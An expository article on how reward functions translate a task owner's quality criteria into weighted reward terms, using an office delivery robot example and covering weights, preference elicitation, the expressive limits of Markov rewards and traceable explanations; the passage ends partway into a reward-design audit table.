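# How reward functions encode a task owner's quality criteria, and whether explanations of a policy can be traced back to them

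## What a task owner wants and what an agent maximizes

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of an artificial agent's behaviour. The agent's algorithm looks for behaviour that maximizes the sum of those numbers. Engineers direct robots, game-playing programs and language models in this way. The people an agent acts for tend to think about qualities such as speed, safety and courtesy rather than numbers, so somebody has to translate those qualities into the reward function. The translation also matters when people ask why the agent acted as it did, because an explanation helps them only if it leads back to those qualities.

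*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that has to carry a package across an office building. Its owner wants the package to arrive quickly, and she wants the robot to avoid collisions and stay out of people's private offices. The robot's map shows the distances between locations, where obstacles are sparse or dense, and which areas are public, semi-private or private. The robot can drive at full or half speed, and at full speed it may collide with obstacles. A direct route is faster, but a detour disturbs fewer people and carries a lower chance of collision. The owner cares about all three criteria, but the robot receives only one number per step.

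A "task owner" here is the person or organisation the agent acts for, whose judgement decides whether it did the task well. The owner need not be the engineer who writes the reward or the people the robot affects. For a self-driving car, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among the stakeholders, and they expect the weight of each to differ between vehicles and regions. The office robot has fewer stakeholders, but they include the people behind the office doors, and the reward will reflect their interests only as far as the owner takes them into account.

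### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual mathematical form for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, and a reward or cost for each step. The delivery robot's state is its location, its speed setting, and whether it has just bumped into something. Its actions are to drive to a neighbouring location or to change speed. The transition probabilities, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They include the risk of collision, since the same drive past the same boxes only sometimes ends in a bump.

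"Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Suppose the owner would forgive the robot's first pass by somebody's desk but not its third. If the state records only location and speed, the reward cannot penalize the third pass more than the first unless the designer adds a count of earlier passes to the state. Knox and colleagues note more generally that a measure of performance over a whole course of behaviour does not always have an equivalent step-by-step reward. The robot may also be unsure which state it is in. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses its own office robot example to describe agents that must act on a probabilistic estimate of the state because their sensors are noisy and incomplete.

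A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state, or sometimes a probability for each action. The robot's policy is like a table with a row for every combination of location and speed. Unlike a route, it also covers the states the robot reaches only after something has gone wrong, such as a bump that leaves it stationary in a side corridor.

The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to the step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. Work on planning and control more often uses a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the agent minimizes it. Sukkerd and colleagues use costs to define their robot's task. The choice makes no substantive difference, but it confuses people who read both literatures.

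The return is the sum of the rewards over a course of behaviour:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. A delivery has a natural end, so designers often set $\gamma$ to 1 and add up the rewards until the package arrives. For a robot that drives around all day, with no such end, Sukkerd and colleagues use the long-run average cost per step. Collisions happen by chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different days. Policies are therefore compared by their *expected* return, the average over all possible outcomes.

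The choice between a discounted and an undiscounted sum also affects how well the return reflects what the owner wants. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Every policy that is sure to deliver eventually then has a return of 1, so delivering sooner doesn't increase the return. The designer can fix this by adding a penalty for every second or by discounting, which makes an early delivery worth more than a late one. But discounting applies to every term in the sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a collision penalty of 10 counts in full on the first step but only as 8.1 on the third, so later collisions matter less, which an owner is unlikely to have wanted.

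One more quantity is needed, because explanations so often start from it. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. For a policy that picks one action per state, it obeys

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big].$$

An action's Q-value is the probability-weighted average, over the states the action might lead to, of the reward for getting there plus the value of carrying on from there. The value of carrying on is zero once the robot has delivered the package. At a junction, the robot compares the Q-value of the door into the offices with that of the public corridor and takes the action with the higher one. Each Q-value combines seconds, collisions and disturbance over the whole remaining journey and every accident that might happen along it, so a useful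 explanation has to separate much of what the Q-value combines.

### Criterion, attribute and reward term

People who discuss an agent's objectives tend to use one word, such as "safety", for three different things. A quality criterion is a property of behaviour that the owner cares about, described in her own terms. A quality attribute is a criterion with a measurement attached. A reward term is the part of the reward function that rewards or penalizes the agent based on that attribute. For the delivery robot, the three might correspond as follows.

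| Criterion, in the owner's words | Attribute that measures it | Term in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring it quickly" | Expected travel time in seconds | A charge for every second |
| "Don't hit anything" | Expected number of collisions | A charge for every collision |
| "Keep out of people's offices" | Expected number of stops at public, semi-private and private locations | A charge for each semi-private location and a larger one for each private location |

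The rows can easily differ in meaning, even though they look like restatements of one another. In Sukkerd and colleagues' scenario, the robot avoids collisions for its own safety, but an owner who says "safety" may well mean the safety of people in the corridor. The attribute in either case is the expected number of collisions, which counts brushing against a cardboard box the same as hitting somebody's ankle. Intrusiveness has a similar weakness because the robot's map classifies areas by kind. Crossing an empty private office at night counts as very intrusive, while crossing a public corridor full of people talking counts as not intrusive at all.

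Anyone can measure an attribute such as travel time for any policy, even one whose reward doesn't include it, but the optimization acts only on the reward terms. If a designer measures collisions but leaves them out of the reward, the robot has no incentive to avoid them. Even if the reward includes a collision term, it may be too small to outweigh a few seconds saved. The size of the term depends on its weight, the factor by which the designer multiplies the attribute before adding it to the others.

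A reward function can contain terms that don't represent any of the owner's criteria. To speed up learning, a designer might give the robot a small reward for every metre it gets closer to its destination. This is a shaping reward, a hint about how to do the task. The owner never asked for closeness itself, and the route she would like best may start by leading away from the destination. Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how outcomes are measured rather than how to achieve them, and to keep any shaping reward separate from the true reward. They concede that the boundary is not always clear when nobody has written down the true objective.

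Sometimes the owner states her preferences as a formula rather than in words. *Explaining Quality Attribute Tradeoffs in Automated Planning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) considers software that adjusts itself while it runs. It notes that stakeholders often express their preferences directly as utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes, and the software then generates its plans from these. Nobody else has to turn the owner's criteria into a formula, but she still has to do it herself, and if she doesn't record what each term was for, the next person to read the formula has to guess.

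### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of a policy answers a question about why the agent acts as it does. The question may concern one action ("why did it turn left here?") or the whole policy ("why does it always go the long way round?"). *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, sorts what can be explained into the decisions and what influenced them, the algorithm that produced them, and the agent's environment. A task owner who asks why the agent always goes the long way round is asking mostly about decisions and their influences, which include the agent's goals. The question also concerns the environment, because in reinforcement learning Baier and colleagues count the task formulation, including its rewards, as part of the environment. They also warn that explaining the objective to an end user can be a hard problem in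 its own right.

Many methods make an agent's behavior easier to understand without referring to its objective. Some highlight the sensor readings that most influenced a choice, but as Baier and colleagues point out, this leaves open how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. Others replace an opaque policy with a legible one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists decision trees and equations among the forms such a policy can take. An owner who reads the branch "at the second junction, at half speed, turn left" in a decision tree knows exactly what the robot will do there, but still doesn't know what purpose the left turn serves.

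One answer to why the robot took the corridor is "this action had the higher value". If an agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, that answer is true of every action it takes, so it explains little about this one. The gap between two Q-values shows how strongly the agent favours one action over another, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that the values give no insight into the costs and benefits behind the preference.

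The other answer, "this route avoids private offices", names something the owner cares about, but unlike the sentence about values, it can be misleading. Suppose the corridor's value is 3 higher than that of the office door. The whole difference might come from the penalty for entering private areas. It might instead come from boxes on the office floor that make collisions likely, with the privacy penalty set so low that it hardly matters. In both cases, the robot takes the corridor and avoids private offices. But if the boxes are the reason, the robot will drive through the offices as soon as somebody removes them, which will surprise an owner who relied on the explanation.

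### The links from criterion to explanation

An explanation is traceable when one can follow its stated reasons back to the task owner's criteria. The chain has six links: criterion, measurement, weight, reward, policy and explanation. For "this route avoids private offices" to be traceable as a reason for the detour, a condition must hold at each link.

1. Criterion: the owner does object to the robot's entering private offices.
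2. Measurement: the rooms marked as private on the robot's map are the rooms she has in mind.
3. Weight: the charge for entering one, compared with the charge for a second's delay, reflects how long she would wait to keep the robot out.
4. Reward: the number that the robot receives at each step includes this charge, and the other terms in the sum are ones she would recognise or at least accept.
5. Policy: the charge made a difference to the route.
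6. Explanation: the sentence reports that difference, and does not just happen to fit the route.

Removing the penalty and checking whether the route changes is a natural but slightly too strict test of the fifth link. If the offices are private and also full of boxes, either penalty might be enough to keep the robot out, so removing only one would not change the route even though both matter. The test would have to remove each penalty in turn and then both together.

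An explanation can be entirely faithful to the reward and still not reflect what the task owner wants, because the reward itself may misstate it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes explanations built from parts of the reward as information in terms of the *agent's* objectives. Those objectives may differ from the owner's, but the explanation is still useful. If an owner is bothered by noise near the meeting rooms and hears that the robot avoids private offices, she learns that something is wrong and roughly where to look. She would not learn this from an explanation that invents a pleasing reason.

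Some of the links depend on record-keeping. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a template for documenting systems of this kind. Its questions cover whether the reward rests on a well-defined metric, how designers chose the scaling if they combined several terms, and whether people can understand the system's decisions through "meaningful intermediate quantities". For the robot, seconds, collisions and private rooms would be such quantities, but a Q-value alone would not.

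### Planned and learned policies

How easily anyone can check the link between reward and policy depends on how the policy was produced. Baier and colleagues use "planning" for methods that generate decisions from a model of the task, and "reinforcement learning" for methods that learn from experience, in the world or in a simulator. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot uses planning. Its designers wrote down the map and the collision probabilities, so a program can compute the expected travel time and number of collisions for any policy, during planning or afterwards. It can also solve the task again with different penalties. Their explanations compare the chosen route with alternatives, which requires both calculations.

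A robot that learns has no such table of probabilities. It tries routes, collects rewards and adjusts its estimates of the Q-values, which can be poor for places it has seldom visited. We can therefore say only that the action it chose had the higher *estimated* value. Its policy may also fall short of the best one for its reward, so what the reward favours may not explain why the robot turned left. Testing whether a penalty caused the turn means removing the penalty and training again, but two training runs can produce different policies by chance, so a single changed route after retraining is weak evidence that the penalty was responsible.

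Planning has its own weakness, because the planner calculates outcomes for its model rather than for the real environment. If somebody stacked chairs in the corridor last night, the planner's expected number of collisions will be wrong for the building even though it is correct for the map, and so will any explanation that quotes it. Baier and colleagues list as an open question how an agent should account for events that its model did not capture. A robot trained in the real corridor can learn about the chairs by running into them, but one trained in a simulator has the same problem as the planner, and its estimates also contain errors.

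## Turning criteria into measurements, weights and a single reward

The delivery robot's designer turns the owner's three criteria into one number per step by choosing a measurement for each criterion and a weight for each measurement, then adding up the weighted measurements. A poor measurement or a badly chosen weight can be corrected, but some reasonable wishes cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, whatever the weights are.

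### Measuring each criterion

Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of measurement, and the delivery robot needs all of them. Collisions are events, so the designer counts them and uses the expected number per delivery. Travel time has a standard unit, but intrusiveness doesn't, so the designer has to invent a scale, for example a penalty of 0 at a public location, 1 at a semi-private one and 3 at a private one. Designers also invent scales when a standard measurement exists but they can't take it, for example when they want to limit a robot's noise but have no sound meter.

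An expected count doesn't show how collisions are distributed across deliveries. An average of 0.6 collisions per delivery could mean a 60% chance of one collision or a 20% chance of three. Either way, the owner should expect about 60 collisions over 100 deliveries, and she can check this by keeping a tally.

A total on the invented scale has no such meaning. If a mild intrusion carries a penalty of 1 and a severe one a penalty of 3, a total of 3 may come from three mild intrusions or one severe one, and the owner may feel very differently about the two. She also can't check the total against anything in the building, because nobody has observed a unit of intrusiveness.

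Choosing a penalty of 3 for a private office also decides how many semi-private areas are as bad as one private office. Suppose everybody agrees that private offices are worse than semi-private areas. That fixes the order of the penalties but not their sizes. With penalties of 1 for a semi-private area and 3 for a private office, a route through four semi-private areas totals 4 and a route through one private office totals 3, so the private office is better on this attribute. If the penalty for a private office is 10 instead, the route through the semi-private areas is better. Both scales are consistent with the agreed order, so the designer has made a trade-off in what appears to be only a measurement step.

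Sukkerd and colleagues deal with this by leaving the total out of the explanation. Their robot reports how many locations it expects to pass at each level of intrusiveness, for example five where it is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive. This makes the explanation intelligible, but the planner still minimizes the total, so the scores of 1 and 3 affect the route without appearing in the explanation. A designer could go further by dropping the scale and counting visits to semi-private and private locations separately, with a weight for each count. The arithmetic would be the same, but the ratio of 1 to 3 would appear among the weights, where someone might question it.

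### Weights as exchange rates

In Sukkerd and colleagues' model, a function $QA_i(s,a)$ gives the amount of attribute $i$ that the robot should expect to add by taking action $a$ in state $s$. The cost of the step is a weighted sum of these amounts:

$$C(s,a) = \sum_i k_i \, QA_i(s,a), \qquad k_i > 0.$$

The symbol $J_i^\pi$ denotes the expected total of attribute $i$ over a whole delivery under policy $\pi$. Because the cost of each step is a weighted sum of its attributes, the expected cost of the delivery is the same weighted sum of their expected totals, $\sum_i k_i J_i^\pi$. So anyone who knows a route's expected minutes and collisions can calculate its expected cost without going through it step by step.

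Suppose we ignore intrusiveness, and the direct route takes 10 minutes with 0.6 expected collisions while the detour takes 15 minutes with 0.2. If the penalty is 1 per minute and $k$ per collision, the direct route has an expected penalty of $10 + 0.6k$ and the detour has $15 + 0.2k$. The detour has the lower penalty when $0.4k > 5$, or $k > 12.5$. The weight $k$ is the number of extra minutes the owner would accept to avoid one collision. Only the ratio between the two weights affects the choice of route, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. This is the simplest case of different rewards with the same optimal policy.

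A weight sets how much of one measurement offsets a unit of another, so it depends on the units of both. Suppose the designer gives each collision a penalty of 15 and measures time in minutes. The direct route then has a total penalty of 19 and the detour 18, so the robot takes the detour. If someone later changes the timer to seconds but keeps the 15, the totals become 609 and 903, and the robot takes the direct route, because a collision now counts as much as 15 seconds of travel instead of 15 minutes. "Safety has weight 15 and speed has weight 1" describes both versions of the robot, so it doesn't mean that safety is fifteen times as important as speed.

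Designers often rescale the attributes before weighting them, to remove the units. Sukkerd and colleagues do this with a linear transformation of each attribute. A common version sets the best available value to 0 and the worst to 1. The two routes differ by 5 minutes and 0.4 collisions, so each of those differences spans the whole scale. Equal weights then make one collision count as much as 12.5 minutes, and the routes tie. If the map also has a very slow route of 20 minutes and 0.1 collisions, the scales span 10 minutes and 0.5 collisions. Equal weights now make one collision count as much as 20 minutes, and the detour scores better. Adding the slow route changes the choice between the other two, even though the robot never takes it. Normalized weights therefore mean little to a later reader unless the designer has also recorded the ranges.

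An owner can also try to infer the weight on collisions from the robot's behaviour. If the robot takes the detour, the weight is at least 12.5 minutes per collision, but it could be 13 or 1,000. These weights lead to different behaviour only when the options change. Suppose the robot could also take a 40-minute tour with 0.1 expected collisions. Compared with the detour, the tour takes 25 more minutes and has 0.1 fewer expected collisions, which is 250 minutes per collision avoided. The robot would take the tour if the weight were 1,000 but stay on the detour if it were 13. An owner who has watched the robot make sensible detours for a month therefore knows rather little about what it would do on the next floor.

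### Asking the owner for the weights

The price should come from the owner, but she may not have one. In their user study, Sukkerd and colleagues gave each participant a list of prices in dollars, such as \$1 per second of travel, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices. Supplying the prices let them score answers as correct or incorrect, but it also meant that the study didn't test whether people could state prices of their own, only whether they could apply the ones they were given.

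Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch of decision analysis that deals with choices between options that differ in several respects. Its standard textbook, Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), builds weights from trade-offs between concrete amounts. The designer might tell the owner that the detour takes 15 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions, and ask how quick a route with 0.6 collisions would have to be for her to like it just as well. If she answers 9 minutes, she would give up 6 minutes to avoid 0.4 collisions, which is 15 minutes per collision. The designer can then check this rate by asking how much time she would give up to avoid 0.2 collisions, which should be 3 minutes. If she says 1 minute, either she answered carelessly or her rate isn't constant, in which case no single weight will represent it.

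Decision analysts also use a method called swing weighting. The designer asks the owner to imagine the worst level of both attributes, 15 minutes and 0.6 collisions, and to say whether she would rather reduce the time to 10 minutes or the collisions to 0.2. Suppose she picks the collisions and gives that improvement 100 points and the other 80. Then 0.4 collisions are worth 100 points and 5 minutes are worth 80, which comes to about 15.6 minutes per collision. Both methods ask about specific amounts. People will also answer "How important is safety compared with speed?", but that question includes no amounts, so their answer can't fix an exchange rate.

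In practice, many designers skip the questions. Hayes (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, writes that practitioners with several objectives generally either pick one or combine them in a weighted sum that they tune by hand, and that both approaches can give poor results. When nobody knows the owner's preferences in advance, Hayes recommends computing a set of good policies and letting her choose. Comparing actual routes is easier for her than stating how many minutes avoiding a collision is worth. Each choice reveals only a range for that value, but a few well-placed choices can narrow it. If she accepts the detour at 15 minutes and would refuse it at 18, avoiding one collision is worth between 12.5 and 20 minutes to her.

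The owner may also have no view on how many minutes of delay would equal one intrusion into a colleague's office. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the conditions that preferences must meet before a reward can represent them. One is completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the owner either prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view is different from being indifferent, so it fails this condition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't encode a goal whose values resist comparison in this way. The designer still has to write down some number, and it will look exactly like the weights the owner did supply unless somebody marks it as a guess.

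### When it makes sense to add

Even an owner who has settled how much each criterion is worth relative to the others may not want them added up. In multi-attribute utility theory, an additive formula fits the owner's preferences only if they satisfy additive independence, which means that her choice between two gambles depends only on the probabilities of each attribute's outcomes, taken separately, and not on which outcomes occur together.

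A choice between two delivery plans can test whether an additive formula fits an owner's preferences. Under the first plan, half of the deliveries take 10 minutes without a collision, and the other half take 15 minutes with one. Under the second, half take 10 minutes with a collision, and half take 15 minutes without one. Both plans give an even chance of 10 or 15 minutes and an even chance of 0 or 1 collisions, so any additive formula gives them the same expected score. An owner who can tolerate a late package or a battered one, but not one that is both, prefers the second plan, so no additive formula can represent her preferences, whatever its weights.

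A weighted sum of minutes and collisions requires stronger assumptions than an additive formula does in general. An additive formula could let the penalty for time rise steeply after minute 14, when the owner's meeting starts, but a weighted sum penalizes every minute equally. It therefore treats her as indifferent between a guaranteed 12.5 minutes and an even chance of 10 or 15, though nobody may have asked her about her attitude to risk.

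Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a designer who uses a single reward can't avoid these commitments with a cleverer formula. An owner in their setup can use any rule to rank policies by their expected totals on several attributes. They prove that if a single step-by-step reward reproduces her whole ranking, a weighted sum of the attributes does too. So no such reward matches her rule unless the rule amounts to a set of fixed exchange rates. They compare this to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining a group's preferences. If the group must be indifferent between two options whenever every member is, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, the attributes take the place of the members.

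### A route that no weights select

Suppose the building also has a middle route, which takes 13 minutes with 0.5 expected collisions. It is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither of the other routes is better on one attribute without being worse on the other: the direct route is faster but less safe, and the detour is safer but slower. The table gives the cost of each route at several prices per collision, with a minute again costing 1.

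| Price of a collision, in minutes | Direct (10 min, 0.6) | Middle (13 min, 0.5) | Detour (15 min, 0.2) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 15.5 | 16 | Direct |
| 12.5 | 17.5 | 19.25 | 17.5 | Direct and detour tie |
| 20 | 22 | 23 | 19 | Detour |
| 40 | 34 | 33 | 23 | Detour |

No collision penalty makes the middle route optimal. It beats the direct route only if the penalty is more than 30 minutes, and it beats the detour only if the penalty is less than about 6.7 minutes.

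Yet an owner could easily want the middle route. She might ask for "at most 0.5 collisions, and then whatever is fastest". The direct route breaks her limit, and the middle route is faster than the detour. A designer who tries to satisfy her by adjusting weights will see the robot switch from the direct route to the detour as the collision penalty passes 12.5, and may conclude that the planner is faulty.

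All of this assumes the robot follows one fixed route. Suppose instead that it chooses randomly each time, taking the direct route with probability 3/4 and the detour otherwise. On average it then needs 11.25 minutes and has 0.5 collisions. This is as safe as the middle route and almost two minutes faster, so the middle route is no longer Pareto-optimal, and the owner's rule, applied to averages, now selects the random mix. However, no collision weight makes the mix strictly best. At a weight of exactly 12.5, it ties with the direct route, the detour and every other mix of the two, and at any other weight it loses to one of the pure routes.

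Whether she should accept the random mix depends on what her limit is for. Hayes gives the example of a power plant, where clean days can make up for dirty ones if the law limits emissions over a year, but not if it limits them each day. Similarly, an owner who counts bumps over a month of deliveries may be content with the mix. But if the robot makes a single delivery of something fragile, there is a three-in-four chance that it will take a route that breaks her limit. Sukkerd and colleagues restrict their explanations to fixed plans partly because the robot carries out a delivery plan only once, and partly because fixed plans are easier to describe. Ease of description also matters for tracing an explanation. "It took the direct route because of a random draw" is true on most days, but it doesn't lead back to any criterion until somebody explains the mix itself.

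Skalse and Abate study a general form of the owner's rule, which is to reach a threshold on one attribute first and then do as well as possible on another. They prove that no single step-by-step reward ranks all policies, including randomized ones, the same way this rule does, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the threshold or none can exceed it. The same holds, with similar exceptions, for strict priorities, where speed matters only when comparing equally safe policies, and for judging each policy by its worst attribute.

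These results concern the ranking of all policies. A much weaker requirement can always be met, since Skalse and Abate note that for any single deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. The designer could get the robot onto the middle route by rewarding it for each metre it drives there. But that reward would include neither minutes nor collisions, so the designer could explain the robot's choice only by saying that it was rewarded for going that way. If somebody closed the corridor, the reward would not sensibly identify the second-best route. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard for a related reason. In complicated tasks the algorithm rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

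Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who hold that a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, including "weighted combinations of objectives", and who regard methods that keep objectives separate as solutions for special cases. The three routes support the claim about weighted combinations, but they make the label "special case" harder to accept, because people often describe safety in terms of limits such as "at most this many collisions".

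### Tasks that no step-by-step reward expresses

So far the designer has tried to build the reward out of measured attributes. A reward without this restriction could assign any number to any action in any state, so it might express more. Such rewards are called Markov rewards when they depend only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied what these rewards can and cannot express.

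"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways for a task owner to describe a task. She may name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies wholly or partly from excellent to unacceptable, or rank particular courses of behaviour, as in "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else get to the halfway point in under twenty". The paper identifies tasks of each kind that no Markov reward expresses.

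Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and it is easy to restate for the robot. On every delivery the robot passes two junctions, and at each it can take the corridor or go through the offices. The owner doesn't mind one pass through the offices but doesn't want two. Three of the four possible policies are equally good (corridor twice, corridor then offices, offices then corridor), and the fourth, offices twice, is worse.

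No Markov reward can express this, because it assigns a reward to each choice separately and the owner objects to a combination of choices. If a policy takes the corridor twice, switching to the offices at either junction alone must leave its return unchanged, so both choices must earn the same reward at each junction. But then taking the offices at both junctions also earns the same total, and the policy that the owner rejects ties with the ones she accepts.

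Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, that each acceptable policy be close to the best and that all of them beat the unacceptable one, even if they don't tie. A penalty of 1 for each pass through the offices meets this requirement here, with returns of 0, −1, −1 and −2. But the reward now contains a preference that the owner doesn't have. The robot will always take the corridor twice, although she was indifferent to a single pass through the offices. An explanation could accurately attribute this choice to the penalty, but not to her criteria.

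Looser demands don't always help. Suppose she wants *exactly one* pass through the offices, so that the robot checks on somebody there without becoming a nuisance. The combined return of the two acceptable policies includes each of the four rewards (corridor and offices at each junction) once, and so does the combined return of the two unacceptable policies. The sums are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

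When a suitable reward does exist, they can find it by a mechanical procedure. For the first form of task, it runs as follows.

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it can expect to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is these frequencies multiplied by the rewards and added up, so it is a linear function of the unknown rewards.
2. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
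3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every policy on the fringe to fall short of them by at least some margin $\epsilon$.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If the largest $\epsilon$ is above zero, output those rewards. If not, report that no reward exists.

Comparing the acceptable policies with the fringe is enough. Abel and colleagues show in their proof that a series of single-state improvements can turn any bad policy into the best one, and that this series must pass through the fringe before it reaches the acceptable set. If every acceptable policy beats the fringe, it therefore also beats the remaining unacceptable policies. In the junction example, the fringe consists of one policy, offices twice. The required ties force its return to equal the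 others, so the largest possible margin is zero and the procedure correctly reports failure.

The procedure is attractive to an owner who finds it hard to set prices, such as a dollar figure for a scuffed wall (an example from Abel and colleagues), because she only has to identify the behaviour she accepts. In one test, they chose two very cautious policies as acceptable for a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. An agent that learned from the computed reward soon matched one of the two. Agents trained with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned slightly different policies, because that reward favours somewhat bolder behaviour.

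The procedure is less attractive for a real building. It runs quickly relative to the length of the owner's list, but the list may be enormous, because twenty locations with three actions at each allow about 3.5 billion policies. It also needs an exact model of the building, and Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments while no single reward suits both. Most importantly, the procedure produces a table of unlabelled numbers for states and actions. The table induces the right behaviour, but none of its entries stands for speed or safety.

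To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions, and ran the procedure on each set. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples. But the results give little guidance about how often owners' tasks fail, because owners don't pick acceptable policies at random.

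### Adding memory to the state

The designer can address this by adding the missing information to the state, as with the count of passes by somebody's desk. Here, the state would record whether the robot has already gone through the offices on this delivery. The designer can then assign a reward of −1 for taking the offices at the second junction if the robot has already gone through them, and 0 otherwise. The four original policies now receive 0, 0, 0 and −1, as the owner asked. The designer can also use this record to reward exactly one pass. Bowling and colleagues give this reply in general terms and credit the construction to a follow-up paper, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*.

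Abel and colleagues took the state as given in the original paper, so the reply doesn't contradict their theorem. In their later summary, they suggest using the procedure as a diagnostic, because if it finds no reward, the state may lack something the task depends on. This seems to be the procedure's most practical use, since a designer can run it on a few junctions without listing the policies for a whole building.

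Other researchers have developed systematic ways to add the memory. *Rewarding Behaviors* attaches rewards to logical formulas about the past and describes an algorithm that enlarges the state as needed. A more recent tool is the reward machine, a small diagram of stages that the agent moves through as it acts. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then reach a market. The reward at the market is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so it depends on what the miner dug up earlier, which the machine's stage records. In robot navigation, *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) proves that a reward that is not Markov in the robot's original state becomes Markov once the state includes one extra quantity that the reward depends on. This kind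 of memory also improves explanations, because the owner would recognize a reason like "It took the corridor because it had already been through the offices" as her own.

Bowling and colleagues show which preferences a reward can express with and without memory. If the owner's preferences over whole histories are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on gambles, independence and continuity, then a reward can express them, though it may have to depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward without that memory, her preferences must also meet a fifth condition. Adding the same first step before two possible continuations may weaken her preference between them but may not reverse it. The owner who wants exactly one pass through the offices violates this condition, because she prefers the offices after the corridor and the corridor after the offices. A reward with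 memory can still express preferences that violate only this condition.

Adding history to the state has drawbacks, the most familiar being that it increases the number of states. Recording whether the robot has been through the offices doubles that number, while recording up to three passes by each of twenty desks multiplies it by $4^{20}$, about a trillion. Designers therefore have to choose which parts of the past to keep, and that choice determines which of the owner's wishes the reward can still express.

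An agent usually needs its reward only while it learns. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out an exception that earlier work had overlooked. If an agent's policy depends on how much reward it has collected so far, it needs the reward, or the sensors behind it, for as long as it operates. In their example, an agent collects points on two objectives, and its owner cares about the lower total. The first step gives 4 points on one objective, selected at random, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. An agent that knows where the first points went picks the other objective and always scores 4, while one that doesn't know picks wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average.

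Training a model to predict the missing reward doesn't solve the problem by itself. The model would predict the average of 2 points on each objective, which never occurs and doesn't help the agent choose. Vamplew and Foale add a safe alternative that always gives 3 points on each objective. An agent that won't see its rewards after deployment should choose this alternative, so they advise training such an agent on the predicted rewards from the start. Suppose the designer trained the delivery robot in a laboratory where cameras counted how often it disturbed people, and its policy depends on the running count. Without cameras in the owner's building, the robot can't carry out that policy, even though it can still see where it is going.

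Memory doesn't help the owner who wants at most 0.5 collisions and then the fastest route. Any one delivery has zero, one or two collisions. The 0.5 is an average over possible deliveries, so it doesn't appear in any record of what happened. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem with such limits to the conditions on gambles. Independence requires that if the owner prefers the detour to the direct route, she also prefers the certain detour to a coin flip between the two. She does prefer the detour to the direct route, because the direct route breaks her limit. But the coin flip averages 12.5 minutes and 0.4 collisions, which is within the limit and faster than the detour's 15 minutes, so she prefers the coin flip. One can call her preferences irrational, or conclude that her limit doesn't belong in a reward and give it to the planner as a separate constraint.

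## Faults found in hand-written reward functions

A more careful designer could have avoided some faults in reward functions, because they don't come from the limits of scoring with a single number. Knox and colleagues looked for such faults in 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving agents, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function, usually by writing to the researchers. All 19 papers date from 2021 or earlier, so the counts describe an early stage of the field.

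### Eight checks for a driving reward

The audit has eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. Most of the checks require only the reward function and some arithmetic, with no training run.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving rather than an outcome, with no guarantee that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
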